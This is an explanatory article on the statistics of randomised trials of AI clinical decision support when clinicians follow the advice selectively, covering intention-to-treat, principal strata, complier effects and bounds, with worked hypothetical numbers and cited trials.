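# Bounding patient harm in randomised trials of AI clinical decision support when clinicians follow the tool selectively

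## What does a randomised trial of AI decision support compare?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians advice about a patient, such as a warning of possible sepsis, a likely diagnosis, or a drug to start or stop. In AI decision support, the advice comes from a model trained on data, for example a neural network that analyses electrocardiograms or a large language model that analyses consultation notes. To find out whether such a tool helps or harms patients, researchers run trials that randomise whether the clinician sees the advice. Clinicians who see it still decide case by case whether to follow it, often for reasons related to the patient's prognosis. This makes it hard to work out how the advice affected the patients whose care it changed.

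Statisticians faced the same difficulty in drug trials, where patients do not always take their pills. They responded by grouping patients into principal strata, which are defined by how each case would turn out in both arms of the trial. When the data do not give a single value for the effect in a stratum, they compute bounds, which are the lowest and highest values the data allow.

The systematic review *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) found only 10 studies of AI-enabled tools in routine care. Two of them, both randomised trials, measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, and neither demonstrated a benefit. Among 184 children with asthma, 12% had an exacerbation with the tool and 15% under usual care, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among 724 adults in physiotherapy for muscle and joint pain,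 59.7% reached a clinically important improvement in function with the tool and 70.3% without it, a difference smaller than the trial's own threshold for importance. The physiotherapists used the tool mainly to reinforce what they already did. Jain and colleagues could not tell whether the advice was poor or hardly reached the patients, because incomplete uptake made the effects hard to interpret. Few of the studies had planned to measure harms.

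### From advice to patient

In these trials, the clinician receives the intervention, but the outcome of interest is the patient's. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, identify this as one of two differences from drug trials. The other is that clinicians may use the tool many times and come to trust it more or less. The software produces a recommendation, which the clinician may or may not see before making a decision that affects the patient. A trial may therefore find no effect because the advice was bad, or because good advice was presented in a form that clinicians ignored.

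Four letters are enough to describe one case:

- Z, assignment, is 1 if the software shows its advice and 0 if it hides it.
- D, agreement, is 1 if the clinician's action matches what the tool recommends. To record D in the control arm, the trial team has to run the tool there unseen, and what counts as a match takes some deciding.
- S, observation, is 1 if the patient's harm outcome is defined and recorded. Showing the advice can change this too.
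- Y, harm, is 1 if a specified harmful event, such as death or treatment failure, happens within a fixed time.

A trial of AI decision support can randomise patients, so that all of one person's visits fall in the same arm, or encounters, so that each visit is assigned separately. It can also randomise clinicians, who then see advice for all their patients or for none, or whole clinics. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance, a little over half of them in medicine. They found that 69% of the trials randomised decision-makers, 19% randomised individual decisions and 4% randomised clusters of decision-makers. Most of the rest used no randomisation and compared people before and after they got the tool.

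The unit of randomisation affects what the two arms represent. If a clinician sees advice for a random half of her patients, habits from the assisted cases carry over into how she handles the next ones. Wang and Baiocchi analyse a simplified case with two possible decisions per patient, in which clinicians agree with displayed advice more often the more of it they have seen. Suppose the tool is right 80% of the time and constant exposure would raise agreement by 20 percentage points. Showing advice in half the cases builds only half of that habit, so agreement ends up 10 points lower than it would under full deployment. Each extra agreement adds a net 0.6 correct decisions on average (0.8 right minus 0.2 wrong), so in the long run the trial understates the tool's benefit by 6 points. Randomising clinicians or clinics avoids this mixing but gives less precise estimates, because patients of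 the same clinician tend to resemble each other.

### The effect of showing the advice

Each patient has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is what would happen if the clinician saw the advice, and Y(0) is what would happen if she did not. The effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody observes because only one of the two outcomes occurs. A trial can instead estimate an average effect. *Principal Stratum Strategy* (2020), a paper on drug trials, states that any such average must compare the two potential outcomes in the same set of patients. Randomisation meets this condition because chance alone forms the arms, so the harm rate in the control arm is a fair estimate of the rate the other arm would have had without the advice.

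A hypothetical trial individually randomises patients, with 10,000 in each arm. Each patient requires one decision, nothing from one case affects another, and the researchers record every outcome.

| Arm | Clinician's decision | Patients | Harms | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown | Agrees with the tool | 7,000 | 380 | 5.4% |
| Advice shown | Does not agree | 3,000 | 300 | 10.0% |
| Advice shown | All | 10,000 | 680 | 6.8% |
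| Advice hidden | Agrees with the tool | 5,000 | 200 | 4.0% |
| Advice hidden | Does not agree | 5,000 | 420 | 8.4% |
| Advice hidden | All | 10,000 | 620 | 6.2% |

Showing the advice raised harm from 6.2% to 6.8%, or by 0.6 percentage points. This is the intention-to-treat effect. Ferreira and Tanni (2026), in *Why intention-to-treat matters*, define the principle behind it: analysts compare participants according to their original allocation, whatever happened afterwards. (In a real trial of this size, sampling error would put a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 1.3 points around the 0.6. The example leaves sampling error aside and treats the percentages as exact.)

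*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) provides a sentence template for such results, and claims that do not fit it usually go beyond what the trial supports. For the example, the completed sentence would be: "Among these patients, assignment to see the tool's advice caused an estimated rise of 0.6 points in harm, compared with assignment to no advice." This claim is sound, and it may be the one that matters most to a hospital about to switch the tool on.

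The result also depends on how these particular clinicians behaved. In a talk summarised by Rethinking Clinical Trials, the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán argued that intention-to-treat effects can differ between trials of the same treatment simply because adherence differs, and that they are not always what doctors and patients want to know. In the example, showing the advice raised agreement from 50% to 70%, and the harm could be quite different in a hospital where it raised agreement to 90%. Applying the result to another hospital requires knowing what happened in the cases where the advice changed the decision.

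### Why followers look safer

Within the arm that saw the advice, comparing patients whose clinicians followed it with the rest can mislead. In the example, 5.4% of patients whose clinicians followed the advice came to harm, compared with 10.0% of the rest. This difference of 4.6 percentage points makes following the advice look strongly protective, even though showing the tool raised harm in the trial.

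The explanation is that the rows contain different kinds of cases. When a patient has textbook symptoms and one obvious treatment, the clinician and the tool reach the same answer independently, and such patients mostly do well. Disagreement is more common when the patient is frail or has several illnesses, or when the clinician has information that the model lacks. Jain and colleagues list comorbidity, competing risks and information unavailable to the model among the reasons clinicians reject advice. Clinicians in the control arm saw no advice, yet the harm rate was 4.4 points lower in cases where they happened to match the tool than in the others, so seeing the advice cannot have produced that gap. If seeing the advice never deters a clinician from the recommended action, then 5,000 of the 7,000 agreeing decisions in the other arm are cases of the same easy kind, and they lower the average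 harm rate whatever effect the tool has on the remaining 2,000.

Two standard comparisons run into this trouble, and both give an effect with the wrong sign. An as-treated analysis groups patients by what the clinician did, regardless of trial arm. It finds 580 harms among the 12,000 decisions that agreed with the advice (4.8%) and 720 among the 8,000 that did not (9.0%), an apparent benefit of 4.2 points. A per-protocol analysis keeps only the decisions that agreed with the advice when the software showed it and those that did not agree when the software hid it. The harm rates are 5.4% and 8.4% respectively, an apparent benefit of 3.0 points.

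Dodd, White and Williamson (2017), in *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, explain why. As-treated analysis disregards randomisation entirely. Per-protocol analysis starts from the randomised arms but then removes different kinds of patients from each, because the protocol requires different things in each arm. In the example, it discards 3,000 hard cases from one arm and 5,000 easy cases from the other, so randomisation no longer balances the remaining patients.

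The classic demonstration comes from the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs that began in the 1960s. Among the men given a placebo, those who took it faithfully had a five-year survival 10.9 percentage points higher than those who did not. The pills were inert, so the difference presumably came from the men themselves. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) draws a more hopeful lesson from the same data than most trialists had. After adjustment for 39 characteristics at the start of the trial and for what clinicians recorded at visits every four months, the gap in mortality shrank to about zero, although the interval around it ran from −12 to 13 points. Adjustment can therefore work if the records capture whatever drives both adherence and prognosis. That condition is hard to meet for AI advice, because clinicians often overrule the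 tool for reasons that nobody entered in the record. AI advice also has no inert version with a known effect of zero against which to check the adjustment.

Comparisons of this kind often appear as evidence for AI tools. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reported that mortality was lowest where doctors' doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs matched the suggestions of a system called AI Clinician. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review article, credits the sepsis alert TREWS with cutting hospital deaths by 3.3 percentage points when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours, compared with alerts that went unaddressed. Nobody randomised which alerts clinicians acted on, so this difference could be biased, although part of it may be real because fast treatment of sepsis may well save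 lives. The primary care review describes a milder case, a non-randomised study of a tool for urinary tract infections. Treatment success rose from 75% to 80% overall and from 75% to 83% among confirmed users, and the larger increase is more exposed to this bias.

### Groups that assignment cannot change

Sorting patients by observed agreement fails because agreement comes after assignment and partly results from it. *Causal Inference* (2017), a survey of the statistical literature, states the general rule that adjusting for such a variable as if it were a baseline characteristic biases the estimate. In 2002 the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed sorting by a pair of potential values instead. Each case has a D(1), whether the clinician would agree if she saw the advice, and a D(0), whether she would agree if she did not. The pair yields four groups, called principal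 strata: cases with agreement either way, neither way, only if the software shows the advice, and only if it hides the advice. As the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out, assignment does not affect the pair, so an analyst may in principle treat it like age or sex, and comparing the arms within one stratum is fair. The same construction works for S, where the useful group is patients whose outcome would be recorded in either arm.

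No one can observe both the decision a clinician makes with the tool and the one she would have made on the same case without it. *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects for Groups* states this limit for principal strata in general. When a clinician in the arm with the tool agrees with its advice, she may have been going to make that decision anyway, or the advice may have changed her mind.

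The data still limit the possible share of cases in which the clinician agrees with the tool only if she sees its advice. With the advice hidden, 50% of decisions disagree with the tool. All the cases in question are among these, so their share is at most 50%. With the advice shown, only 30% disagree. Even if all of that 30% would also disagree with the advice hidden, another 20% must switch to agreement when it is shown, so the share is at least 20%. These bounds are sharp, meaning that these counts alone cannot narrow them, because both 20% and 50% are consistent with every agreement figure in the table.

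At the upper bound, clinicians in 30% of cases would have to abandon the recommended action because the tool recommends it. An analyst who finds that absurd can assume it never happens, which makes the share exactly 20%. The narrowing comes entirely from the assumption. With a million patients per arm and the same percentages, the sampling error would nearly vanish, but the bounds without the assumption would still be 20% and 50%.

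## What counts as following the tool?

The figure of 20% depends on how the trial team records agreement. Software logs several things that could be counted as following the advice, and the counts can differ widely within one trial. The easiest to log is whether the clinician opened the advice. The log may also show that she acknowledged it, usually with a click. With more work, the team can check whether her action matched the recommendation. The tool's effect on patients depends on whether the advice changed her action, which no log records.

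Suppose that clinicians in the example opened the advice in 90% of the cases where the software showed it, and acknowledged it in 80%. The counts would then be:

| What the trial team counts | Cases out of 10,000 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician opened the advice | 9,000 | 90% |
| The clinician acknowledged the advice | 8,000 | 80% |
| The clinician's action agreed with the advice | 7,000 | 70% |
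| The clinician's action changed to agree because of the advice | 2,000 (estimated from both arms) | 20% |

Recent studies define following the tool differently. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (2026) counts a response only if the alert triggered a clinical action, which excludes acknowledgments but includes opening a set of suggested orders. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), on blood pressure in kidney disease, also tracks drugs that doctors ordered from the alert and later discontinued, which a count of orders would treat as successes. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) reports that prescribers accepted 56.55% of a machine-learning system's alerts and made a change each time, but sometimes they only added a missing diagnosis to the record, which can leave the patient on the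 same drug.

Only the last row of the table describes compliers, the cases in which the clinician acts as the tool recommends only if she sees the advice. Some laboratory studies ask for a decision before revealing the advice, but this doesn't identify compliers with certainty, because a clinician who changes her decision might have done so on second thoughts anyway. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), physicians prescribed fluids and blood-pressure drugs in a simulated intensive care unit, then saw an AI's suggestion. They changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%).

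A study of ear disease suggests that this worry is justified. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 ear specialists and trainees to diagnose 100 images, first alone and three months later with an AI's diagnosis available. The first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of the 1,300 readings, and in 395 of those the clinician changed to the AI's answer. But in 33 other readings, the clinician's first diagnosis was correct and matched the AI's, and the second was wrong. Yi and colleagues attribute this to clinicians reading the same image differently on different occasions. The same variation presumably explains some of the 395 changes to the AI's answer, and three months of extra experience may explain others.

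### The four strata, case by case

The four principal strata for agreement have standard names. Take a tool that recommends stopping a patient's antibiotic:

| Stratum | Advice hidden | Advice shown | How it might come about | Share in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-taker | Stops | Stops | The infection has plainly cleared | 50% |
| Never-taker | Continues | Continues | The clinician knows of an abscess that is missing from the record | 30% |
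| Complier | Continues | Stops | She meant to give two more days to be safe, and the advice persuades her otherwise | 20% |
| Defier | Stops | Continues | The tool's stated reason contains an error, which makes her wary of stopping | 0% |

The shares follow from the two agreement rates and one unknown, the share of defiers, d. With the advice hidden, the clinician's decision agrees with the tool in 50% of cases. These are the always-takers and the defiers, so always-takers are 50 − d. With the advice shown, the decision disagrees with the tool in 30% of cases. These are the never-takers and the defiers, so never-takers are 30 − d. The remaining 20 + d are compliers. The 20-point gap between the arms therefore measures compliers minus defiers. The monotonicity assumption, that there are no defiers, sets d to zero and gives the shares in the table.

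Under monotonicity, a case is a never-taker if the clinician's decision disagrees with displayed advice, and an always-taker if the decision agrees with hidden advice. If the decision agrees with displayed advice, the case could be either an always-taker or a complier.

The names come from trials in which people may refuse the treatment. Wang and Baiocchi avoid them because the clinician receives the assigned assistance, but her decision may or may not match the recommendation. They call the four classes always aligned, never aligned, yielding and contrarian. A case's class also depends on the clinician's prior exposure to the tool. The same case might be never aligned on her first day with the tool and yielding after months of use, so they define one set of classes for first exposure and another for sustained exposure. The share of compliers in a six-week trial may therefore not hold a year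 after deployment.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) uses "comply" in a broader sense, based on what a person would do if the algorithm recommended acting, recommended not acting, or made no recommendation. She complies if she would adopt either recommendation, ignores if she would make the same decision regardless, and defies if she would do the opposite of whatever it recommended. In a fourth pattern, "change", either recommendation would reverse the decision she would make without one. Suppose a clinician would adopt either recommendation but was already going to stop the antibiotic. If the tool recommends stopping, she complies in this sense, but the case is an always-taker because the recommendation doesn't change her decision.

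McLaughlin and Spiess assume monotonicity, which rules out the defy and change responses. They think rational people would rarely respond in these ways unless the algorithm was badly designed or the people had perverse incentives. The assumption seems a fair default when the tool gives only a recommendation. It is less secure when a language model also explains its recommendation, because a poor explanation can discredit a good recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess also stress that responses depend on the whole design, including the interface and how often the algorithm recommends each action. A redesigned screen could therefore turn never-takers into compliers even if the quality of the advice stayed the same.

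### Why the tool has to run unseen in the control arm

Measuring the control arm's 50% agreement rate requires running the tool there without showing clinicians its output, which Wang and Baiocchi call silent deployment. The tool should be the same version as in the intervention arm and use the same kind of information at the same point in the visit. Otherwise, the difference in agreement between the arms could partly reflect different recommendations.

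A trial in the courts of Dane County, Wisconsin, shows the design clearly. An official there decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signed promise to return to court or to demand cash bail. A risk assessment system scores the person's criminal history and age, and recommends one or the other. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe how court staff calculated the scores for every case but passed them on only when the case number ended in an even digit. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published the counts from which the following rates come (gaps calculated before rounding):

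| Recommendation | Agreement, scores hidden | Agreement, scores shown | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release on a signature | 510 of 599 (85.1%) | 543 of 613 (88.6%) | 3.4 points |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) | 8.3 points |
| All cases | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) | 5.6 points |

Three quarters of decisions agreed with the scores when the official could see them, but most of those would have agreed anyway. Under monotonicity, 69.9% of cases are always-takers, 24.5% are never-takers and only 5.6% are compliers. Ben-Michael and colleagues report a standard error of 2.0 points, which gives a range of roughly 2% to 10% for the complier share. If defiers are possible, the observed rates allow a complier share of up to 30%.

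Officials imposed cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the scores and 25.6% with them. The overall rate barely changed because the scores led to cash bail for some people and release for others. The trial could detect these modest, opposing effects only because it held a recommendation for every case in both arms, including cases where the scores were hidden from officials. The final evaluation, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), found larger shifts in some groups. Among people scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new criminal activity, release on a signature fell from 58% to 45%. Griffin and colleagues found no significant change in new arrests, missed court dates or days in jail.

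### One-sided and two-sided non-adherence

In many trials, clinicians in the control arm cannot open the tool. If D meant "opened the advice", it would be 0 for every control case. Statisticians call this one-sided non-adherence. There can be no always-takers or defiers, and the complier share is the proportion who open the advice when they can, 90% in the example. Agreement can occur in both arms, because a clinician who has never seen the recommendation can still happen to make the recommended decision. Non-adherence is then two-sided, and estimating the complier share requires agreement rates from both arms.

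The analysis plan for BATCH, a British trial of 1,951 children in hospital with suspected or confirmed bacterial infection, separates these levels unusually well. The tool was not AI. It was a blood test, procalcitonin, whose result fed an algorithm that advised on continuing or stopping intravenous antibiotics. Schoenbuchner, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Biomarker-guided duration of antibiotic treatment in children*, define three steps, which staff record at every clinical review:

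1. The test result was available.
2. The clinician considered it.
3. The clinical decision agreed with the algorithm.

A clinician who considers the result and then overrules the algorithm still adheres to the trial's policy, because the protocol requires her to consider the result but leaves the decision to her. The plan also distinguishes advice to continue antibiotics from advice to stop them, which matters for safety because wrongly continuing and wrongly stopping carry different risks. It proposes estimating the effect among compliers at several of these levels.

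Children in the BATCH control arm had no procalcitonin test, so the algorithm had no result to use. This is not a problem for the first two steps, because control clinicians cannot consider a result that does not exist. At the third step, however, nobody can tell how many control clinicians made the decision that the algorithm would have advised. An analyst can restore one-sidedness by defining D as "saw the advice and acted in line with it", which is 0 for every control case. But in the report's main example, that definition makes 70% of cases compliers, and the advice changed nothing in five sevenths of them.

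The CLOT trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center's children's hospital had a similar gap, but its prescribing data partly fill it. Every day, a model calculated the blood clot risk of each child in both arms. For high-risk children in the intervention arm, a haematologist reviewed the records on weekdays and recommended preventive blood thinners to the treating team when they seemed suitable. Walker, French and colleagues (2023) report in *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* that the teams started treatment after only 74 of 287 recommendations (25.8%). According to the medical center, doctors feared that the drugs might cause a major bleed, although none occurred among the children treated on these recommendations.

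No haematologist reviewed control children for the trial, so it is unknown how often their care matched what the advice would have been. Walker and colleagues report that children received preventive blood thinners in 231 of 8,717 admissions with the intervention and 154 of 8,710 without it. That is about 77 extra, close to the 74 recommendations that teams acted on. The advice therefore probably changed the decision in most of those 74 cases, although the confidence interval runs from about 39 to 115 extra treatments. Officials in Dane County usually agreed with the scores, which seldom changed their decisions, whereas doctors at Vanderbilt usually declined the advice but mostly changed their treatment when they accepted it.

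The rate of following the tool also depends on the denominator. The 74 treated children account for 26% of recommendations but 0.8% of admissions in the intervention arm. A trial that randomises every admission can therefore have a tiny complier share even if doctors accept a good part of the advice they receive.

### Why a follower is usually a mix of cases

Clinicians differ in how often they follow a tool, but they don't divide neatly into those who follow it and those who don't. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a 2014 study of rule-based warnings about drugs and kidney function, found that doctors overrode 78.2% of the warnings. The 40 prescribers who each triggered more than 20 warnings overrode 90.5% of them, and the rest overrode about 70%. Even the 25 heaviest overriders accepted one warning in twenty. In a sample of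 overrides, 29.4% were judged clinically appropriate, so a high override rate reflects both sound decisions and poor ones.

Newer figures range just as widely. *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease*, a systematic review from August 2026, found adherence between 17% and 74% in five studies that gave figures; another four reported no adherence outcome. In a trial of alerts that encouraged doctors to stop medicines, *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* (2026) estimated a 0.69% probability that a doctor would act on an alert. Each further alert in the same visit roughly halved the odds, so a doctor who would act on an alert that appears alone may well dismiss it when there are several.

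Seniority also affects how often clinicians follow the tool, but within each grade the decision still varies from case to case. Yi and colleagues found that when a clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's, ear professors switched to the AI's diagnosis in 65.8% of readings, senior residents in 84.0% and junior residents in 79.7%. When they rejected the AI's diagnosis, professors were correct in 11 of 26 readings and junior residents in only 8 of 48.

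At Vanderbilt, teams mostly declined the recommendation for reasons to do with the patient, such as an imminent discharge, a central line due to come out within a day, or a consulting specialist's advice against treatment. Walker and colleagues found clots in 7 of the 74 children whose teams followed the recommendation (9.5%) and in 9 of the 213 whose teams did not (4.2%). Doctors seem to have followed it in the higher-risk cases, and after adjustment for predicted risk there was no clear difference between either group and the controls. This pattern is the reverse of the main example, where the followed cases look safer.

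So "complier" describes a single case, defined by the patient, the clinician, the day and the recommendation. One clinician can contribute cases to all four strata in a single morning, even in a trial that randomises clinicians.

### What a yes-or-no record leaves out

Clinical decisions involve doses, durations and conditions, so a clinician can follow advice partly. Suppose a tool recommends halving a drug from 1,000 mg to 500 mg. The clinician would keep the full dose without the advice and cuts it to 750 mg with it. The case is a complier if any reduction counts as agreement, but a never-taker if only the exact dose does. The stricter definition classes the patient as unaffected by the advice, even though the advice changed the prescription. Changing the cut-off for agreement can move many cases between strata, so the trial team should set it before seeing the outcomes.

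The Dane County analyses made simplifications of this kind. Imai and colleagues reduced four levels of recommendation to two and set aside conditions of release such as monitoring. They grouped the officials' bail decisions into three levels, which the agreement table above reduces to two. An official who responded to the scores by raising bail from $500 to $5,000 would count in either arm as agreeing with a recommendation of cash bail.

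The record can also miss timing. If advice about sepsis brings antibiotics forward by two hours, but the record shows only that the patient received them, the case agrees with the tool in both arms and looks like an always-taker, even though the patient may have benefited from the advice. McLaughlin and Spiess mention timing and effort as parts of a decision that a yes-or-no variable misses. A recommendation can affect the outcome through either one, they note, even when the recorded decision stays the same.

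## What is the effect where the tool changes the clinician's decision?

In the main example, showing the advice raised harm by 0.6 percentage points across all patients and changed the decision in a fifth of cases. If the advice had no effect on harm in the other cases, the whole increase came from that fifth, and the average effect in those cases is 0.6 / 0.20 = 3 percentage points. This is the local average treatment effect (LATE), the average effect on harm among compliers.

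The economists Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist proved the general result in "Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects" (1994). With Donald Rubin, they restated it in terms of the four strata in "Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables" (1996). *Bridging Methodologies* (2024), a review of Angrist and Imbens's work, bases its account of the method on these two papers and one other. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) lists independent versions of the idea from 1979 onwards, some of them only for trials with one-sided non-adherence.

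### Cancelling the patients whose care did not change

The harm rate in each arm is a weighted sum of the harm rates in the strata. Randomisation gives both arms the same mix of cases, so the weights are the same too. If a, n and c are the shares of always-takers, never-takers and compliers, and there are no defiers, then:

- Harm with advice shown = a × (always-takers' harm rate) + n × (never-takers' harm rate) + c × (compliers' harm rate with advice shown)
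- Harm with advice hidden = a × (always-takers' harm rate) + n × (never-takers' harm rate) + c × (compliers' harm rate with advice hidden)

The first two terms are identical in both lines, because assignment makes no difference to always-takers and never-takers as long as it works only through the clinician's decision. Subtracting one line from the other leaves c × (the difference in harm among compliers). The left-hand side is then the intention-to-treat effect, and c is the gap in agreement between the arms. Dividing gives:

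LATE = (harm rate shown − harm rate hidden) ÷ (agreement rate shown − agreement rate hidden)

The same reasoning gives the compliers' harm rate in each arm. In the arm with advice shown, 300 of the 3,000 identifiable never-takers came to harm (10%). In the other arm, 200 of the 5,000 identifiable always-takers did (4%). The 7,000 agreeing decisions in the arm with advice shown include 5,000 always-takers and 2,000 compliers, with 380 harms in total. The always-takers account for about 200 of those harms, which leaves 180 among the compliers, or 9%. The 5,000 disagreeing decisions in the other arm include 3,000 never-takers and 2,000 compliers, with 420 harms in total. Subtracting the never-takers' 300 harms leaves 120 among the compliers, or 6%.

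| Stratum | Share | Harm rate, advice hidden | Harm rate, advice shown | Contribution to overall harm, hidden | Contribution to overall harm, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 50% | 4% | 4% | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Never-takers | 30% | 10% | 10% | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Compliers | 20% | 6% | 9% | 1.2 points | 1.8 points |
| All | 100% | 6.2% | 6.8% | 6.2 points | 6.8 points |

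The two harm rates also give the relative increase in harm, which cannot be calculated from the 3-point difference alone. Harm rose by half among the patients whose care the advice changed, but by only a tenth across the trial.

The per-protocol analysis of the same trial found an apparent benefit of 3.0 points, although the true effect was a harm of the same size. *Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance* (Papazoglou, Waddingham and Young, 2025) compared the two methods in simulated trials modelled on a study of a breathing device for pregnant women with sleep apnoea. When patients took the treatment either fully or not at all, the ratio above always gave an unbiased estimate of the effect among compliers. The per-protocol estimate was unbiased only under certain patterns of non-compliance, for example when it was random. When patients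 could comply partly, neither method was consistently better, which is another reason to define agreement carefully before the trial.

Software usually computes the ratio by two-stage least squares. The first stage predicts agreement from assignment, giving 50% for every patient in one arm and 70% in the other. The second stage fits a line relating harm to predicted agreement. Harm rises by 0.6 points when predicted agreement rises by 20 points, so moving from no agreement to full agreement corresponds to a 3-point rise in harm. Because the prediction depends only on chance assignment, it doesn't depend on which patients were easy cases.

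### What the division assumes

Five assumptions support the result:

1. **Random assignment.** Chance alone decides who sees the advice. Without this, the strata could have different shares in the two arms and would not cancel.
2. **Exclusion restriction.** Showing the advice affects the patient only by changing whether the clinician agrees with it. This is what lets the always-takers and never-takers drop out.
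3. **Monotonicity.** There are no defiers, who would add a fourth term that does not cancel.
4. **A non-zero complier share.** If the advice changes no decisions, there is nothing to divide by.
5. **No spillover between cases.** One patient's assignment does not affect another patient's care or outcome.

In a well-run trial the first assumption holds by design, and the agreement rates show whether the fourth is plausible. The next section discusses how the second and third can fail. The fifth is a particular problem for decision support because clinicians learn from the tool. Wang and Baiocchi therefore use a weaker version, in which a clinician's decision may depend on what the tool has shown her for her own earlier patients but not on what it has shown her colleagues. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed addressed how behaviour changes with repeated use.

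Dividing by the complier share also magnifies sampling error. If we ignore any clustering of patients by clinician, the 95% interval of about −0.1 to 1.3 points around the intention-to-treat effect becomes about −0.4 to 6.4 points among compliers, roughly five times as wide. The trial would need about 25 times as many patients to estimate the LATE as precisely as it estimates the overall effect. The division cannot make an inconclusive trial conclusive, because the uncertainty grows along with the estimate.

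The problem gets worse as the complier share shrinks, since the share is itself an estimate. In the Dane County courts, the gap in agreement was 5.6 points, with a range of about 2 to 10. An intention-to-treat effect of 0.6 points would imply a LATE of about 11 points if the gap is 5.6, 30 points if it is 2, and 6 points if it is 10. With a first stage that weak, the ratio gives little information about the size of the effect, and the intention-to-treat effect is the safer main result to report.

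### Medicines in Sierra Leone

In *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026) used this method in a trial of software that forecasts demand and advises supply planners how much of each medicine to send to each health facility in Sierra Leone. The government chose 5 of the country's 16 districts at random to use it first, in mid-2023. Planners there could override the recommendations. Consumption of the allocated products was an estimated 19% higher than it would have been without the tool. Consumption measures access, so the trial does not directly show whether patients came to less harm.

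Chung and colleagues then used assignment as an instrument, meaning a source of chance variation in whether planners followed the tool. They argue that assignment affected outcomes only through planners' use of the tool (the exclusion restriction), because patients and facility staff did not know about the deployment and deliveries changed only where planners adopted the recommended amounts. Spillover was a risk because all districts draw on one national stock. The government limited it by fixing the control districts' supplies first and letting the tool allocate only what remained.

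The trial team measured compliance on a scale from 0 to 1, according to how close the actual allocation was to the recommended one. They therefore had to assume that consumption rises linearly with compliance, which a yes-or-no measure does not require. Assignment raised compliance by 0.887, and the estimated effect of full compliance was 0.115 standard deviations of consumption, which the team translated into a 37% improvement among compliers.

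Following the advice can explain little of the jump from 19% to 37%. Dividing by 0.887 increases an effect by only 13%, which would turn 19% into about 21%. On the original scale, the main analysis found an effect of 0.116, practically the same as the 0.115 among compliers. Most of the jump comes from the conversion into percentages. For the 19%, Chung and colleagues compared average consumption with its predicted level. For the 37%, they calculated a percentage for each product and took a simple average, so products with low and erratic consumption can pull the figure up. A reader can catch this kind of discrepancy by checking that the LATE equals the intention-to-treat effect divided by the first stage, with all three on the same scale.

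### Describing compliers without naming them

In the main example, the data give only a probability that any one patient is a complier. That probability is 29% (2,000 in 7,000) if her clinician agreed with displayed advice, 40% (2,000 in 5,000) if her clinician disagreed with hidden advice, and zero otherwise.

However, the economist Alberto Abadie showed in 2003 how to estimate a wide range of compliers' average characteristics, as *Labour by Design* (2022) recounts. The simplest version repeats the subtraction with a baseline trait in place of harm. Suppose that 30% of all patients in the trial are over 75. The figure is 20% among the always-takers, who are identified in the control arm, and 45% among the never-takers, who are identified in the other arm. The always-takers are half of the patients, so they contribute 10 points to the overall 30. The never-takers are three tenths, so they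 contribute 13.5 points. Compliers are the remaining fifth and contribute the other 6.5 points, so 32.5% of them are over 75.

This calculation relies on random assignment and monotonicity, but not on the exclusion restriction, because showing the advice cannot change a patient's age. A trial team can run it for any trait recorded before the visit, such as kidney function, number of medicines or the clinic attended.

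The harm rates in the table also profile the three groups. With the advice hidden, 4% of always-takers, 6% of compliers and 10% of never-takers came to harm. So the tool changed decisions for patients at intermediate risk but had no influence on decisions in the riskiest group. In *Going beyond LATE*, Chen, Flores and Flores-Lagunes (2016) compare baseline traits across strata to judge which group would probably do better under the same treatment. Such a ranking matters to anyone who wants to extend the result beyond compliers.

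### What if every clinician followed the tool?

If a hospital considers making the tool's recommendations compulsory, or a vendor proposes letting the software act alone, the relevant effect is the one across all patients, including those whose clinicians refused the advice. The LATE does not provide this effect, because the trial has no data on how never-takers would fare if their clinicians did what the tool recommends, or how always-takers would fare if theirs did not.

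In 1990, the econometrician Charles Manski proposed filling such gaps with the most extreme possible values. Harm is a yes-or-no outcome, so the missing rates must lie between 0% and 100%. If every clinician followed the tool, the always-takers would contribute 2.0 points to overall harm, the compliers 1.8 points, and the never-takers 0 to 30 points, for a total between 3.8% and 33.8%. If no clinician took the recommended action, the never-takers would contribute 3.0 points, the compliers 1.2 points, and the always-takers 0 to 50 points, for a total between 4.2% and 54.2%.

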